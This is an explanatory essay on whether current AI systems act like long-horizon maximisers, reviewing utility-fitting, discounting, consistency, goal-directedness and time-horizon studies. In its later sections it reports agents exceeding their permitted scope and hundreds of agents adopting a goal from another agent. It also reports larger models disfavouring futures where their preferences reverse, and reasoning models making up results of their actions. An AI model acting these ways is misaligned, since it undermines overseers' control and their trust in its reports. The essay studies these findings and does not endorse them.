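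## Do present AI systems behave like long-horizon maximisers?

Researchers have begun to test how closely AI systems resemble maximisers, mostly using large language models. These models learn to predict text, and developers then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many newer systems are agents, which can also run programs and work for hours without further instructions. Language models' answers to simple questions fit a utility function quite well, but the fit is worse under stricter tests. There is little evidence about how far into the future any aims of the models' own might extend.

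### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". "Prefer" here means only that the model picks that outcome. They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders because some models favour one letter.

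A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The utility of outcome i follows a bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The probability that the model picks i over j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose less poverty has a mean utility of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick less poverty 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the choices, and the researchers check whether these also predict choices they left out.

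Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger and more capable models chose more decisively and rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced such a cycle. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

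Some of this agreement comes from how language models work. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model answering with a single token (a word or part of a word) selects it by the same formula economists use for a person with noisy utilities. The model gives each possible answer a score and is more likely to choose answers with higher scores. Its answer to any one question will therefore fit some utility function. The better evidence is that one set of utilities predicts answers to thousands of different questions, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

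### Money now or money later

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They used the answers to estimate how much delayed money each model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbola closely fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. Among the models that gave consistent answers, the hyperbola fitted the more capable ones better.

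Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays. But that weight also depends on how steeply the curve falls at first. If a one-year delay halves the value of money, a five-year delay leaves 17% of it under a hyperbola, compared with 3% at a constant discount rate. If a one-month delay halves the value, a five-year delay leaves less than 2% even under a hyperbola.

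Hyperbolic discounting also fits poorly with long-horizon maximising, because it can lead an agent to reverse its own plans. The models had no use for the money and had learned from the writing of people, who often discount in this way, so they may have been reproducing human answers. The longest delay was five years, half the working threshold for a long-range goal.

### Do the answers depend on the question?

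Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options, and put the questions after long passages of software code. These changes hardly affected the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

All these versions still forced the model to choose. The paper reported that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the lack of a neutral answer could produce such results. A ranking of countries appeared on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but the scores were more even on a five-point scale that allowed the model to value lives equally.

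The fitting method can exaggerate small differences because it treats a consistent choice as a strong preference. Suppose a model would rate two outcomes equal if given that option, but when forced to choose, it picks the same one 90% of the time. The formula puts their utilities 1.28 standard deviations apart, as it would for a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues reply that models often show indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B", which cancels out when the researchers average over both orders of the outcomes. But averaging does not correct the exaggeration when a model breaks ties based on the content of the outcomes.

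In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a stricter test. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, giving seven versions in total. Then they compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a cure for a painful disease to a new national park should still prefer the cure if it also works faster. More generally, strengthening an outcome should never make the model less likely to pick it over the same alternative.

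On average, only 59.5% of these comparisons passed. The table shows the results for six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
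| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size predicted consistency less well. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, which is evidence that consistency does not simply increase with scale.

The test is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 45% makes a whole ladder fail. Most choices did follow the ladder, and a curve that moved in only one direction accounted for about 93% of the variation. But a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, because its rate of picking them would never fall. Ajayi and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, which may partly explain its high score.

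### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

If a utility function fitted to a model's choices also guided its other behaviour, the model should work harder when its work could bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

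Other language models compared the pieces without seeing the promised outcomes. They chose the piece written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, and the confidence interval included 50%. So the utilities that predicted the writing models' choices well had no detectable effect on what they wrote.

The models could have done better, since judges preferred the work they produced after a plea for strong effort 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to at least some of the promised outcomes, doing worse work when the outcome was plainly harmful than when none was promised. Perhaps they treated the sponsor as fictional, or perhaps their training affects how they respond to harmful requests but gives them little reason to pursue good outcomes. Either way, Zhou and Ackerman's results are a good reason not to treat a model's ranking of outcomes as a set of aims.

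### Working towards a goal in the instructions

Models do work towards goals that people give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully they use their abilities when they do. If R is how well a model performs, R₀ is how well random choices would perform, and R* is how well the model could perform if it made full use of its abilities, then its goal-directedness is

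(R − R₀)/(R* − R₀).

For example, the researchers asked models to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. Towers built from random pairs average 15 centimetres. If a model can measure blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has, and a skilled model scores much lower if it uses little of its ability.

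To find R*, the researchers tested each skill separately. Each reading of a block's height was slightly inaccurate, but the models could improve their estimate by taking as many readings as they liked. They took several when their only task was to find the height, but when measuring was the first step in building a tower, they took fewer and often picked the wrong blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Encouragement in the instructions helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it still fell short of what it could do.

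Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stopped measuring early could have been balancing the task against finishing quickly. The eight models they tested date from before May 2025, and they left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, although the method can still separate effort from ability.

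*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent by changing its surroundings without making its task harder. The agent performed well despite these changes, and also when goals required intermediate steps. It did less well when the task became harder, and irrelevant features that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

In both studies the researchers set the goal, so a system could score 1 on every task and still have no goal once the task was over. Xu and Rivera's test for goals with few rewards comes closer to measuring far-sightedness, since an agent may have to plan many steps ahead to reach a reward. They also trained one version of the language model Llama 2 on a single token from each text and another on every token, and built a program that could use the models' internal activity to tell them apart. But a model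 that learns from fewer tokens isn't necessarily planning further ahead, so this is weak evidence about long-range aims.

### Systematic and random errors

A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to separate systematic errors from random ones. They split a system's average squared error into two parts:

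error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the right answer. Variance is how widely its results scatter around their own average. Suppose we ask three systems to order 100 chairs, four times each:

| System | Chairs ordered | Bias² | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
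| C | 100, 120, 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

System A behaves as if its target were 110 chairs. System B makes errors of the same size, but they don't point to any other target.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and adapted the formula to multiple-choice answers and software tests. Randomness accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

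Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain this, although harder questions do take longer. When Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each science question into those with longer and shorter reasoning, the longer ones had a higher random share, even though they were about as accurate. But giving a model a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced the random share in most cases. So reasoning doesn't always make answers more erratic, and an unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

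In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. The random share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The random share can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, the random share rises from 20% to 50% while the total error falls by 80%.

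Hägele and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The random share describes only a system's failures, so a system that is right 99 times in 100 and fails unpredictably once may still be very good at pursuing its goal. They also chose tasks with clear right answers, and they worry that systematic errors would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing in training.

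### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents, the time horizon, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, not how far ahead they look. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it by giving each model tasks and recording how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

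These horizons have grown quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

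Even an exact figure wouldn't measure how far ahead a model's own aims extend. The hours are how long a person would need for the task, and the model may finish much sooner. A pocket calculator can do a clerk's morning of arithmetic in a second without planning ahead at all. METR also sets the goal, which ends with the task. A model with a 16-hour horizon might have no preferences about what happens afterwards, and a much weaker model could have a distant aim that it lacks the ability to pursue.

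The time horizon is more useful for estimating what a system could achieve if it had a distant aim. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon and is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. Its chance of completing a 40-hour task without help is about 10%. It would struggle with a project lasting years unless it could check its work, recover from mistakes or get help from people.

### Aims within a task and aims beyond it

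A system pursues an aim within a task because the task calls for it, and drops the aim when the task ends. An aim that outlasts the task would affect what the system did in later, unrelated tasks, even if nobody asked for it. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its website and, a week later, to write a sales report. If the agent uses the second job to make further changes to the website, its aim has outlasted the first job. If it only writes the report, we have no sign of a lasting aim, however hard it worked on the website.

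METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents in a 2026 test kept pursuing their task's goal beyond the scope they had permission for. This shows that agents can persist with a goal within a task despite its limits, but not whether they would have continued after the task ended or returned to the same goal while doing something else.

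According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, hundreds of agents in that incident adopted a goal that another AI agent had supplied. If so, they picked the goal up from their surroundings rather than starting with it. But a goal that passes between agents could also outlast the agent that started with it, as a custom can outlast the people who began it.

A habit that appears in every task isn't necessarily a lasting aim. A chatbot may be polite in millions of conversations without trying to make the world more polite in the long run. A model that prefers lower poverty whenever researchers ask may otherwise do nothing to reduce it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. A system that wanted to protect its aims would give such answers, but the researchers accept that the answers don't show models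 actively resisting change.

A system could have a lasting aim without remembering its earlier tasks. Copies of a model share the same network, so if training had given that network an aim, each copy could advance it a little without knowing what the others had done. For example, a thousand copies working for different companies might all recommend the same supplier. Only someone who compared many conversations would notice the pattern, and its cause might be a shared bias rather than an aim.

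Researchers could test whether the copies want the supplier to prosper or just have a bias towards recommending it by creating a situation where a recommendation would harm its business. Copies that want it to prosper should stop recommending it, while copies with only a bias should continue. Researchers could also vary how long a choice takes to help the supplier, from a day to ten years, and measure how much of their current task the copies would sacrifice at each delay.
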